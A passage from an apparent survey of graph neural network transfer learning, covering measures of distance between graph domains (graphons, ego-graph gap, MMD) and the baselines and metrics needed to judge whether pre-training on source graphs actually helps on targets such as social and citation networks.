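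GLADC scored 11.6 on ZINC, which is much worse than chance. This score means that, given an unusually small molecule and one of a familiar size, it rated the small one as more normal 88% of the time. A detector can therefore rate the graphs a researcher considers unusual as more normal than the familiar ones.

### Why hard to detect does not mean hard to classify

Detecting that the inputs have changed is a different task from classifying them correctly despite the change, and a model can do well at one and fail completely at the other.

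Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, tested eight detectors on artificial graphs with 1,200 nodes in three classes and 16 features per node. Some directions in the feature space carry information about the class, and others carry only noise. For half of the test nodes, they rotated the noise directions by 45 degrees. This changes the distribution of the features but not the probability of each class given a node's features. A classifier that had learned the correct rule from features to classes could therefore keep using it, while a perfect detector would flag every rotated node. None of the detectors came close to doing so, and their average scores were between 48.9 and 51.5 on this shift, on a change to the links, and on both together.

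In the opposite case, the target graphs look exactly like the source graphs, but their two labels are swapped. No method can detect this shift without labels, and a classifier that was perfect on the source would misclassify every target graph.

A single GNN can classify familiar nodes well but detect new ones poorly. In another test by Cai and colleagues, half of the nodes belonged to new classes. A GNN labelled 98.4% of the nodes from familiar classes correctly, but three detection scores from the same GNN separated familiar from new nodes with a ROC-AUC of only 59 to 61. A simple statistical model of the raw features reached about 80. Poor detection can therefore be a weakness of the detector, even when the shift is quite visible in the data.

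### Comparing graphs by their statistics

The most direct way to measure distance is to describe each graph with a few numbers and compare them. Common choices are the average number of links per node, the clustering coefficient and homophily. These take little computation, but the measured distance depends on which numbers the researcher picks. Homophily also requires labels, which the target graph often lacks.

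Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions instead of single averages. It needs a kernel *k*, a function that gives a high value for similar items and a low value for dissimilar ones. For items $x, x'$ drawn from the source and $y, y'$ drawn from the target,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if items from different domains are on average as similar as items from the same domain. The items can be nodes or whole graphs, but the researcher must first represent them in a common form, just as for running a GNN on both graphs. As Zhu and colleagues point out in their 2026 theory of transfer, MMD does not reflect any difference that this representation loses. If every node is represented by its degree alone, two graphs with the same degrees have an MMD of zero, even if their nodes are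 linked in different ways.

Gromov-Wasserstein distance needs no shared features because it compares the relations within each graph. It looks for the best way to match the nodes of one graph to the nodes of the other. With $A$ and $B$ as the two tables of links, its squared value is

$$\min_{T}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(A_{ij}-B_{kl}\right)^2\,T_{ik}\,T_{jl}$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the share of node *i* that the matching assigns to node *k*. The cost is low if the matching sends linked pairs in one graph to linked pairs in the other. In this basic form, the distance ignores features and labels.

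It also mixes real differences with chance ones. Suppose a random process links each pair among three nodes with probability one half. It may produce a triangle the first time and a chain of three nodes the second. The squared distance between the two graphs is 2/9, although the same process generated both. For transfer, we usually want to know whether two domains differ, not whether two particular graphs do.

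Structure alone can identify the process that generated a graph, at least in simulations. Zhu and colleagues trained models without node features to recognise which of eight random processes had generated a graph, and the best version was wrong less than 5% of the time. Real categories were harder to recognise. On COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks from different scientific fields, their basic model named the wrong field 44% of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that the categories differ in structure, not that a model trained on one category fails on another.

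### Comparing the processes that generate graphs

Zhu and colleagues separate chance from real differences by comparing the processes that generate the graphs. They describe each process with a graphon, a function $W(u,v)$ that maps two positions between 0 and 1 to a number in the same range. To generate a graph, one gives each node a random position and computes $W$ for every pair of nodes. In many applications $W$ is the probability of a link, but Zhu and colleagues use it directly as the link's weight. The same graphon can generate a graph of a hundred nodes or a million, so graphs of different sizes can be compared.

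Any finite graph also has its own graphon. Dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into one equal piece per node splits the unit square into a grid, and each cell takes the value of the matching entry in the graph's adjacency matrix.

Each graphon defines an operator

$$(T_W f)(u) = \int_0^1 W(u,v)\,f(v)\,dv$$

which is the continuous version of adding up a feature *f* over a node's neighbours. The distance between two graphons is the operator norm of $T_{W_1}-T_{W_2}$, the largest output that this difference can produce from any function of size 1. It is small if adding up over neighbours gives nearly the same result in both domains for every possible feature. Since the order of the nodes is arbitrary, the theory allows any rearrangement of one graphon's positions before the comparison.

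The main theorem bounds how much a fixed model's output can differ between a graph from one domain and a graph from another:

$$\text{output difference} \;\le\; L\,C\,(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_{\text{gra}} + \varepsilon_2)$$

The terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are sampling errors, the distances between each graph and the graphon that generated it, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gra}}$ is the mismatch between the two graphons. $L$ measures how sharply the model's output changes with its input. $C$ does the same for the positional encodings, which are numbers that describe each node's place in the graph and are the model's only input features. This version applies to models that treat the nodes as an unordered set and use the links only through the encodings. For message-passing models, $C$ becomes $1+C$ because the links also affect the output directly.

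The sampling errors shrink as graphs grow. For a graphon whose values change with position at a rate of at most $\Lambda$, the error for a graph with *n* nodes is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$c\,\Lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

for some constant *c*. Going from 128 nodes to 2,048, sixteen times as many, reduces this limit by a factor of about four. The mismatch term does not shrink at all, so larger samples of two different domains do not bring the domains closer together.

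### What the theorem assumes

The theory covers only dense graphs, in which the number of links grows with the square of the number of nodes. Citation and social networks are sparse. In Cora, for example, links join only about 0.15% of the possible pairs of nodes. Because the operator divides by the number of nodes, Cora's operator has a norm of at most 0.04, and so does its distance from an empty graph. Almost any two large sparse networks would look close together by this measure. Zhu and colleagues expect a similar decomposition to hold for sparse graphs, with different rates and constants, but have not proved it.

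The labels must also depend on graph structure alone. The theory does not account for node features, such as the words in a paper or a user's profile, and it addresses the classification of whole graphs. Most transfers from citation to social networks involve classifying nodes with features, so the theorem does not apply to them.

A more technical condition concerns the positional encodings, which come from the operator's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern that the operator only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. When two eigenvalues are close, a tiny change to the graph can mix their eigenvectors, which makes the encodings unstable. The proof therefore requires each eigenvalue in use to be more than $2\varepsilon$ away from all the others, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change between domains. For a graphon, zero always counts as one of the others,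 so $\varepsilon$ must be less than half the size of the smallest eigenvalue the encodings use. As a result, the guarantee covers fairly similar domains but not distant ones, where a forecast would be most useful.

Finally, there must be a limit $L$ on how much the model's output changes when its input changes slightly. Zhu and colleagues estimated $L$ for two pre-trained foundation models, AnyGraph and GFT, on datasets with between 2,700 and 144,000 nodes. The estimates were about 4.4 for AnyGraph and 20 for GFT, and varied little between datasets. The method changes the input slightly in 30 random directions and records the largest change in output, so it gives only a lower bound for $L$. In a space with many dimensions, 30 random directions can easily miss the one that changes the output most.

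### Three graphons with two blocks

Two graphons, each with two equal blocks, illustrate what the distance captures. In the first, which resembles a homophilous network, the link probability is 0.6 within a block and 0.2 across blocks. The second resembles a heterophilous network, with these probabilities reversed. The mean density is 0.4 and every node has the same expected degree in both.

Let $s(u)$ be +1 for positions in one block and −1 for positions in the other. The two graphons are then

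$$W_1 = 0.4 + 0.2\,s(u)s(v), \qquad W_2 = 0.4 - 0.2\,s(u)s(v)$$

As labelled, their difference is $0.4\,s(u)s(v)$. Applied to the function *s*, it returns $0.4\,s$, so the distance is 0.4. A rearrangement of the first graphon replaces *s* in $W_1$ with another pattern $s'$ of +1 and −1. If *r* is the average of $s(u)s'(u)$, which measures how well the two patterns agree, the distance becomes

$$0.2\,(1+|r|)$$

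With no rearrangement, *r* is 1. The best rearrangement swaps half of each block with half of the other, so the patterns agree half of the time and *r* is 0. This gives the minimum distance, 0.2.

A third graphon halves every link probability, to 0.3 within and 0.1 across. Its distance from the first is also 0.2, and rearranging cannot reduce this because their mean densities differ by 0.2.

| | First graphon | Reversed | Half as dense |
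|---|---|---|---|
| Link probability within and across blocks | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| Mean density | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Chance that two neighbours of a node are linked | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| Distance from the first, as labelled | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Distance from the first, best rearrangement | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of a node's neighbours in its own block | 75% | 25% | 75% |

Suppose the blocks are classes and the nodes have features, which takes the example beyond the theory. A GNN trained on the first graphon learns that about three quarters of a node's neighbours share its class. The same is true in the half-density graph, so a model that averages over neighbours should do about as well there if nodes still have plenty of links. In the reversed graph only a quarter of the neighbours share the node's class, and the model would mislabel most nodes, as in the reversed random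 graphs of Ma and colleagues. Both targets are equally far from the source, so the distance can't predict which transfer will succeed in this example.

The distance as labelled distinguishes the two targets, at 0.4 and 0.2. But computing it requires knowing which block in the target corresponds to which block in the source, and this is usually what the model has to predict. The statistics in the table do not predict transfer any better. Density and clustering both change more from the source to the target where transfer works, and density does not change at all for the target where it fails.

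The theorem gives no guarantee for either pair. The first graphon's eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the gaps between them are 0.2, but the theorem requires gaps of more than 0.4 when the mismatch is 0.2. The jump at the edge of each block also violates the smoothness condition that the bound on sampling error requires.

Even where the theorem applies, it limits the change in a model's output, not the change in its error. Suppose a model gives one graph a score of 0.9 for the correct class and another a score of 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5. If both scores fall by 0.2, the first prediction stays right and the second becomes wrong. A model can also fail when the distance is zero, if the correct label changes but the output does not.

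### Tests with larger graphs and altered generators

In one of Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the distance and the error moved in opposite directions. They generated graphs from eight smooth graphons and trained a model to recognise which graphon each graph came from. Training graphs had 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 nodes, totalling 100,000 nodes per graphon. The test set had 40 graphs of each of these sizes and 40 with 2,048 nodes.

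They then varied the share of the 100,000 nodes that went into graphs of the two larger training sizes. As this share rose, the distance between the positional encodings of the training and test data fell steadily, but the test error fell at first and then rose. Errors on the largest graphs soon dropped to almost zero, while errors on the familiar sizes kept growing because the training set contained fewer and fewer small graphs. A message-passing model gave the same U-shaped curve. The training mix with the smallest distance would therefore have produced a worse model than one in the middle.

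The number of eigenvectors in the positional encodings had a similar effect. Using more of them increased the distance between training and test encodings almost steadily, while the error fell before it rose. The first few eigenvectors carried enough information about the graph to outweigh the effect of the extra distance. The theory also implies that encodings based on a group of eigenvectors should be more stable than those based on individual ones, but the experiments did not clearly confirm this. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the version they tested, which learned its encodings during training.

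In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues took the model with the best mix of sizes and replaced half of the test graphs with graphs from altered graphons, increasing the distance in steps. The error on the unaltered half stayed about the same. The error on the altered half rose sharply at the first step and made up most of the total error from then on. This supports the theory's claim that a mismatch between generators can account for most of the error even when the model has learned its task well. But a distance that mainly shows whether two graphons differ is of little help in ranking several sources that all differ from the target.

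The theory's practical advice, to use larger graphs to reduce the sampling error, did not work well on real data. To apply it, Zhu and colleagues estimated a graphon for each class and added artificial graphs generated from it to the training set. On COLLAB, adding 1% lowered the error from 43.8% to 40.7%, but adding 5% raised it to 47.5%. On a set of Reddit discussions, the largest improvement was 0.2 points. On IMDB-BINARY, which contains networks of actors, the error was 46.31% in four of the six settings and 53.69% in a fifth. These two figures add up to 100%, which suggests that the model was putting every graph in the same class.

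### The ego-graph gap

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning of Graph Neural Networks with Ego-graph Information Maximization*, proposed a measure that someone can compute before training. It treats a graph as a collection of ego-graphs, each consisting of one node and everything within *k* steps of it, which is the part of the graph that a GNN with *k* layers uses to represent that node. For a source with *n* nodes and a target with *m*, the gap is

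$$\Delta = \frac{\tilde{C}}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\tilde{L}_{i}-\tilde{L}_{j}\right)$$

where $\tilde{L}_i$ is the normalised Laplacian of the ego-graph around node *i*. $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest stretching factor of the difference, and $\tilde{C}$ is a constant. A random sample of fewer than 1,000 pairs is often enough for a good estimate, even for large graphs.

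The gap averages over all pairs of ego-graphs, so a graph with varied neighbourhoods has a gap above zero even from itself. The gap is therefore not a distance in the strict sense, and a large value can mean that the source and target differ or that each has varied neighbourhoods.

The same paper introduced a training method, also called EGI, in which a GNN learns to recognise which edges belong to a node's ego-graph. The theorem behind the gap bounds the difference between this method's training losses on the source and the target. The theorem assumes that node features depend on the graph's structure, as a node's degree does.

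In a first test, Zhu, Yang and colleagues generated 40 graphs with each of two random models. In the forest-fire model, a new node links to an existing one, and its links then spread to that node's neighbours. In the Barabási model, new nodes are more likely to link to well-connected ones. They trained each method on a single graph and tested whether its representations could identify nodes with equivalent positions in other forest-fire graphs. They used node degrees as features and, as the baseline, a GIN (a common message-passing network) with random weights.

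| Accuracy on forest-fire graphs | Trained on forest-fire (gap 0.752) | Trained on Barabási (gap 0.883) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GIN | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| VGAE | 49.8 | 43.2 |
| DGI | 57.8 | 59.1 |
| EGI | 71.0 | 61.6 |

EGI did much better with the closer source, as the gap suggests. DGI, another self-supervised method, did slightly better with the more distant one. VGAE, which learns to reconstruct links, did worse than the untrained network with either source. When every node had the same features, nearly all of the transfer disappeared, even though the links and the gap were unchanged. EGI then scored 37.6 and 34.6, close to the untrained network's 35.8.

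Zhu, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in three airport networks, training on European flights and predicting how busy airports in the United States and Brazil were. The gaps were almost equal, at 0.869 and 0.851, and so were EGI's gains over the untrained network, at 3.0 and 3.2 points. But DGI lost 6.7 points in the United States and 2.7 in Brazil. The gap's link to the results is therefore specific to EGI, the only method the theorem covers. The gap does not measure how hard a transfer is for GNNs in general.

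The strongest evidence that the gap predicts transfer comes from gene interaction networks. The task was to identify which genes are transcription factors, meaning that they control the activity of other genes. EGI trained on one brain cancer network and ran on others. It beat the untrained neural network when the gap was below 1 and did worse when the gap was above 1. Someone choosing a source network would want a clear threshold like this.

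The test was small, however, with one source network and six targets. The collection has networks for 50 cancers, but Zhu, Yang and colleagues used only seven because the labels in the rest were so unbalanced that differences in performance disappeared. The threshold of 1 may not apply to other graphs, because it comes from these results and the constants in the theorem are unknown. All seven networks also describe the same kind of data, which makes this a near shift. The gap measures only differences in links, while a citation network and a social network would also differ in features and labels. Zhu, Yang and colleagues add that the gap may fail for tasks that depend on the whole graph, such as finding communities, because it compares only neighbourhoods.

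### GraphGlue's measure of transfer effort

In *Multi-Domain Riemannian Graph Gluing for Building Graph Foundation Models*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) attempt to measure transfer between very different domains. Their method, GraphGlue, pre-trains one model on several source graphs and treats the learned representations as pieces of a curved surface. A new graph that fits smoothly onto this surface should be easy to transfer to. To compute the measure, they link the new graph to the nearest sources and add two penalties together.

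One penalty checks triangles for consistency, as GAUGE does. The other concerns volume. Each point *i* on the surface has a matrix $G_i$ that describes how its representation stretches when the input changes slightly, and the determinant of $G_i$ gives a local volume. The penalty for three points *i*, *j* and *k* is

$$\left|\log\frac{\det G_i}{\det G_j}-\log\frac{\det G_j}{\det G_k}\right|^2$$

The penalty is zero for volumes of 2, 4 and 8, because the ratio is one half both times. It is 0.48 for volumes of 2, 4 and 4, because the growth stops abruptly.

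Sun and colleagues tested the measure on Computers, an Amazon product graph, after pre-training on graphs of papers, Reddit posts, proteins and molecules, and on a knowledge graph. The triangle penalty soon vanished. Over 2,000 rounds of adaptation, the volume penalty and the model's test loss both fell and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that the measure reflects how much effort transfer takes.

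This is weak evidence that the penalties can predict transfer. Adaptation minimises a loss that includes both, so they should fall during training whether or not they are related to accuracy. The test also tracks one target over time, whereas predicting transfer requires comparing many pairs of graphs before adaptation starts.

Adding as many as six more datasets to the pre-training collection gave somewhat better evidence. On Computers and Reddit, the transfer loss fell and one-shot accuracy rose with each addition, though accuracy with five labels per class barely changed. But Sun and colleagues added the datasets in only one order, and the second was Photo, an Amazon product graph like Computers. The trend could therefore reflect the number of datasets, the particular ones chosen or the smoother surface.

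Another experiment in the same paper counts against using distance to choose sources. On GraphGlue's learned surface, proteins and molecules lie far from Reddit, while papers and products lie close to it. Yet adding proteins and then molecules to Reddit in pre-training steadily improved GraphGlue's one-shot accuracy on Reddit. GCOPE's accuracy tended to fall with the same additions. Yu and colleagues likewise found that closeness in topic did not predict which targets would benefit from broader pre-training.

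Two graphs on the same topic can have very different links, so measured distance and topic could fail to predict transfer for different reasons. A direct test would compute the distance between many pairs of graphs, including citation and social networks, before any training, and then compare those distances with the transfer results of several models. The papers that introduced the graphon theory, EGI and GraphGlue do not include such a test.

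## What should a transfer score be compared with?

A model can score high on a target graph without having learned anything useful from its source. The score may instead come from the target's own features, links and labels, from unequal class sizes, or from a language model, and each possibility needs its own comparison.

The table lists five, starting with the simplest.

| Compare the transferred model with | If it does no better, its score may come from |
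|---|---|
| chance, or always naming the largest class | guesswork or class sizes |
| a training-free baseline, such as a fixed rule | a simple calculation on the target |
| the same model without edges | the nodes' own features |
| a model trained only on the same target labels | those labels |
| a model pre-trained on the unlabelled target graph | the target's own features and links |

A sixth model, trained on plenty of target labels, is a reference for how well the task can be done. A transferred model can score well below it and still be useful where labels are scarce.

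### Transfer gain and the normalised score

Transfer gain measures what source training added:

$$G = S_{\text{with source}} - S_{\text{without source}}$$

Both models get the same target labels, and ideally they have the same architecture and adapt to the target in the same way. A negative gain is called negative transfer.

A second number puts tasks with different numbers of classes on one scale. If $S$ is the model's score, $C$ the score expected by chance and $R$ the score of the fully supervised reference, the normalised score is

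$$N = \frac{S - C}{R - C}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% on a social network with two equally common classes and 28% on another with five. Fully supervised models reach 80% and 60%. As a fraction of the gap between chance and full supervision, the first score is (50 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0 and the second is (28 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.2, so 28% is the better result. But if a model with the same few labels and no source training scores 30% on the second network, the transfer gain is −2 points, which means source training made the model worse even though it still beats chance.

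The normalised score is unreliable when the reference is close to chance. On Deezer, GraphAny scores 52.0% and the target-trained GCN scores 53.7%, which gives a normalised score of 0.54 although neither is much better than guessing.

Some papers use the same name for a different measure. Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, rescale the scores on each dataset so that the worst model in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are included. One of their GCNs gets 0.83 on four classification datasets, where some very weak models set the zero point. It gets 0.24 across all ten datasets, because those weak models cannot do the six regression tasks and are left out of the comparison.

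### When accuracy misleads

Chance accuracy is one divided by the number of classes only if the model guesses evenly. Someone who knows the class sizes can do much better by always naming the largest class. *NeighborDiv* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4.6% of the accounts in T-Finance, a network of financial accounts, are anomalous, so calling every account normal is about 95% accurate. The best citation-trained model in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues scored 60.8% on T-Finance. A model with one labelled example per class has no information about how rare fraud is, so 50% is a fair chance level for it. But accuracy is the wrong measure for this task, because calling every account normal scores about 95% and finds no fraud.

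The same problem can make weak models look excellent. In Questions, a graph of users of a question-and-answer site, the larger class contains 97.02% of the users. *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies between 97.0% and 97.3% for all eight models compared. The paper's own model, NodePFN, scores 97.02%, which it would also get by assigning every user to the larger class.

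Macro-F1 is a better choice when the model must label every node and the classes are unequal. On T-Finance, a rule that labels every account normal gets an F1 of 98 for normal accounts and 0 for anomalous ones, so its macro-F1 is 49. ROC-AUC suits models that rank nodes by suspicion, since it needs no cut-off and a model that gives every node the same score gets 50. Average precision is stricter when positives are rare and only the top of the ranking matters, because it rewards a model for placing true positives first. A random ranking gets an average precision of about the share of positives in the data.

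### A fixed rule against trained detectors

Wei and colleagues tested whether anomaly detectors trained on one graph do better on others than a formula that involves no training. Their rule, NeighborDiv, looks for nodes whose neighbours are unusually varied or unusually alike. It first compresses each graph's features to eight numbers per node with SVD. For node *i*, it then computes the cosine similarity between every pair of neighbours *p* and *q* and takes the variance of these similarities:

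$$D_i = \mathrm{Var}\{\cos(x_p, x_q)\}, \qquad \Delta_i = |D_i - D_{\text{median}}|$$

The further $D_i$ is from the graph's median, the more suspicious the node. Suppose a node has four neighbours, two from each of two unrelated groups. Two of the six pairs of neighbours have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of 0, so the variance $D_i$ is 0.22. A second node, whose four neighbours all come from one group, has a variance of 0. If the median is 0.05, the first node deviates from it by 0.17 and the second by 0.05. The calculation doesn't use the node's own features.

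The trained methods learned from one of four source graphs: Facebook (social), Amazon (e-commerce), PubMed (citation) or Elliptic (finance). They then ran on seven targets without any target labels. The table gives ROC-AUC for NeighborDiv, IA-GGAD (the trained method with the best average) and an even simpler rule based on each node's clustering coefficient. IA-GGAD's scores are averages over the four sources.

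| Target | NeighborDiv | IA-GGAD | Clustering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 61.7 | 88.1 | 70.2 |
| YelpChi | 61.5 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Reddit | 51.2 | 58.8 | 44.3 |
| T-Finance | 91.1 | 57.7 | 64.0 |
| Tolokers | 56.2 | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Disney | 72.5 | 46.1 | 65.8 |
| Questions | 58.3 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Average | 64.7 | 58.6 | 57.8 |

NeighborDiv wins on average and on four of the seven targets. IA-GGAD beats it on Cora, Reddit and Questions, but the margin is large only on Cora, the one target with artificial anomalies. Even the clustering rule comes within a point of IA-GGAD's average.

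The scores by source also give little sign that the choice of source matters to IA-GGAD.

| Source | IA-GGAD, seven targets | IA-GGAD, Cora | IA-GGAD, Reddit | AnomalyGFM, seven targets | AnomalyGFM, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 58.2 | 87.8 | 58.0 | 54.2 | 58.2 |
| Amazon | 60.0 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 51.0 | 49.4 |
| PubMed | 58.5 | 88.1 | 58.8 | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| Elliptic | 57.9 | 88.0 | 59.2 | 53.2 | 53.8 |

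On Reddit, IA-GGAD does slightly better after training on citations than after training on another social network. AnomalyGFM, a foundation model for anomaly detection, does best on Reddit after training on Facebook, as one would expect. On T-Finance, IA-GGAD does worst after training on Elliptic, the only other finance graph.

IA-GGAD may have learned something that can be learned equally well from any of the four sources, or its performance may come mostly from its architecture, with training adding little. Testing an untrained copy would help distinguish these explanations, but Wei and colleagues did not do this. They also weighted the two parts of its anomaly score using the best published value for each target that had one, so some of its results benefit from tuning on the target.

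NeighborDiv's average lead depends largely on T-Finance. Without that target, the lead shrinks from six points to 1.4, and by average precision on the other six targets, IA-GGAD is ahead, 15.1 to 10.4, because of its strong result on Cora. The T-Finance result itself looks sound, since 415 of the 500 accounts that NeighborDiv ranks as most suspicious are true anomalies. Scores on Disney are imprecise because it has only 124 nodes, about six of them anomalous.

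The formula is fixed, but Wei and colleagues chose it by comparing several versions on the same seven test graphs and adopting the best one. Measuring deviation from the mean instead of the median would have lowered the average to 57.9, below IA-GGAD's. Nodes with fewer than two neighbours have no pairs to compare, so they all get a neutral default score. About a third of the nodes in YelpChi get this score. Leaving them out of the test lowers ROC-AUC from 61.5 to 51.6, so most of the rule's apparent success on that graph comes from the default score.

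Despite these weaknesses, NeighborDiv is a serious problem for claims of transfer on the four targets where it wins. A trained detector that loses to this formula may have learned something from its source, but what it learned was less useful than a quick calculation on the target.

### Evidence that training does add something

An untrained copy of a model is a direct control for the effect of training. Sato (2026) used one in *Training Graph Foundation Models on The Web Graph* to test Acacia, a 315-million-parameter transformer trained on hyperlinked web pages. Each page's features are its words condensed into 64 numbers, and its label is its web domain. Acacia's weights stay fixed when it runs on a new graph.

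In the first test, Acacia is given up to 128 nodes around the node it has to label, along with any known labels among them, and may choose only from those labels. In the second, it is given a smaller neighbourhood plus one or two labelled examples of each class, added to the input as separate subgraphs. The table gives accuracy for the untrained copy first, then for the trained model.

| Test | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed | ogbn-products |
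|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the neighbourhood | 41.1 → 58.2 | 33.1 → 39.5 | 19.8 → 19.9 | 45.0 → 66.0 |
| Examples of each class | 15.3 → 54.3 | 17.3 → 39.4 | 33.7 → 37.4 | 2.4 → 68.4 |

Training helps on three of the four datasets in the first test and on all four in the second. The exception is PubMed, because only 60 of its 19,717 papers have labels. Many neighbourhoods therefore contain no label, so the correct answer is unavailable. Chance accuracy on PubMed is 19.7%, below the 33.3% expected from three classes. On Cora it is 41.9%, about three times the 14.3% expected from seven classes, because the labelled papers near a given paper often all share its class.

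On Cora, the trained model scores lower in the second test than in the first, but its transfer gain over the untrained copy rises from 17 to 39 points. The first score is higher because of homophily: linked nodes tend to share a label, which makes many labels easy to predict. Without the untrained copy for comparison, the first test would have looked like the stronger evidence of transfer.

On the second test, Acacia's normalised scores are 0.60 on Cora, 0.49 on CiteSeer and 0.09 on PubMed, using as the reference the GCN results that Choi and colleagues list for the standard 20 labels per class. An untrained transformer is easy to beat because it labels nodes more or less at random. Sato does not compare Acacia with a simple rule such as copying the most common label nearby. The experiment is good evidence that a model can carry knowledge from web pages to papers and products, but it does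 not show whether that knowledge works better than the rule.

NodePFN passed this harder test, beating every training-free method that Choi and colleagues tried on Cora, Pubmed, Wisconsin and Texas. They pre-trained it on about 250,000 artificial graphs, half with purely random links and half with communities that varied in homophily. On a new graph, it takes the labelled nodes as input and predicts the labels of the rest without changing its weights. The training-free methods included label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, and linear classifiers like the ones inside GraphAny. All of these methods also use the target's labels, so the labels alone cannot explain NodePFN's lead.

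Even so, someone has to choose settings for each new graph. The published settings average features over neighbours four times on Cora and not at all on Wisconsin, which in effect gives the model information about whether a node's neighbours are useful. NodePFN was trained only on artificial graphs, so its success is not evidence that training on citation networks helps a model on social networks.

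### Models without edges

A graph model can score well without using the graph. The usual control is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that uses only each node's own features. In the results Choi and colleagues list, an MLP scored 67.6% on Cornell, a graph of university web pages, while a graph convolutional network (GCN) scored 35.1%. On Actor, the MLP scored 34.0%, higher than both the GCN (28.6%) and NodePFN (33.0%).

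Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, collected 27,723 published results from 885 papers and found that graph methods do no better than the best known MLP on Texas, Cornell, Actor and Wisconsin. In 57.3% of the papers that report results for Cornell, that MLP beats every other kind of method in the paper. All four graphs belong to the "social and web" domain in the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, so a model could transfer well to this domain by learning to ignore each node's neighbours.

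NodePFN's results show how much the edges can matter on other datasets. On Cora, the full model scored 82.1%, while a version without any graph component scored 53.1%. A similar edge-free model scored 74.1% when given features that had already been averaged over neighbours, so this fixed calculation accounts for most of the difference. On Wisconsin, the same averaging lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 51.4%, while NodePFN reached 79.2%.

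Edges in the source graphs can also hurt transfer. *ReCoG* (2026) reports that removing a large share of them improved transfer between domains for four existing methods. It attributes this to message passing, which mixes node features differently in each graph and so places conflicting demands on a shared model that has to reconstruct them. An edge-free control is therefore worth running twice, once with the source edges removed and once with the target edges removed.

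### The same target labels without the source

For citation-to-social transfer, the most important control is a model trained only on the same target labels. Yu and colleagues trained a GCN from scratch with one label per class, and comparing it with the models they pre-trained on citation networks alone gives a rough estimate of the transfer gain.

| Target | GCN without source | Average gain of citation-trained models | Gain of the best one |
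|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | 48.6 | −5.7 | +1.5 |
| Wikipedia | 48.0 | +3.0 | +11.2 |
| Actor | 26.5 | −1.1 | +2.4 |
| Chameleon | 26.7 | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| Products | 21.1 | −6.4 | +3.2 |

The average gain is negative on four of the five targets. On Wikipedia it is positive, but the spread is so wide that the three-point gain could easily be chance. The best model shows a gain on every target, but it can only be identified after seeing the results. Yu and colleagues focus mainly on the best models and on pre-training on all topics, and conclude that foundation models clearly improve on ordinary GNNs for most unseen targets.

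These gains are approximate because the GCN differs from the foundation models in more than its lack of source training. Yu and colleagues also trained a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and it scored 23.9% on Actor. The average gain on Actor is +1.5 points over the GAT, compared with −1.1 over the GCN. Comparing each foundation model with a control that has the same architecture but starts from random weights would avoid this ambiguity.

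Target-only models do even better with careful tuning. Platonov and colleagues compared nine foundation models with improved versions of standard GNNs, each tuned over 100 training runs. On a product classification task, a tuned GCN reached 70.0%, while GCOPE, SAMGPT and MDGFM scored 19.6%, 14.6% and 9.1%. The tuned GNNs beat these and three other foundation models on every dataset where those models could run. Only models that learn from synthetic data, much as NodePFN does, did better than the GNNs. One of them, GraphPFN, came first on all ten datasets after fine-tuning.

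Someone with five labelled users could not tune a GNN over 100 runs, because no labels would be left to compare the versions on. Source training may help more then. *MDGMIX* (2026), which introduces a method for pre-training on several domains, reports higher one-shot accuracy than all competing methods, including those that adapt only to the target. The gains were clear on Chameleon and on arXiv papers.

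### Pre-training on the target graph itself

Self-supervised training can also use the target graph's unlabelled nodes and edges alone. If this works as well as pre-training on many graphs, the other graphs were unnecessary. Yu and colleagues tested this by pre-training GraphPrompt on each target graph, then giving it one label per class. The foundation models had been pre-trained on the same unlabelled graph and 19 others.

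GraphPrompt beat all eight foundation models on Cora and on Elliptic, the Bitcoin network. On the HIV molecules, it had the highest macro-F1, 36.2 to 35.3, but GCOPE had higher accuracy, 54.2% to 50.5%, so Yu and colleagues' claim that GraphPrompt also won there holds only for macro-F1. On ACM, a method designed for graphs with several node types and trained only on that graph beat every foundation model by a wide margin.

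The other graphs did help in some cases. GraphPrompt correctly identified 5.5% of relations in the knowledge graph FB15K237, compared with 17.3% for the best foundation model. The methods differ in design as well as in training data, so neither result isolates the effect of the extra graphs. To isolate it, a researcher would have to pre-train one method twice, once on the target alone and once on the target with the other graphs.

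### Weak baselines

A transfer gain is only as reliable as the baseline score it is measured against. If a researcher spends a week tuning the transferred model and an hour tuning the baseline, part of the gain comes from the extra tuning.

Ritzert's leaderboard suggests that weak baselines are common. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a score that another paper had already reported for the same method and dataset. This was true of 16.8% of individual results. In 38.5% of the cases Ritzert examined, using the better published score would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best known result.

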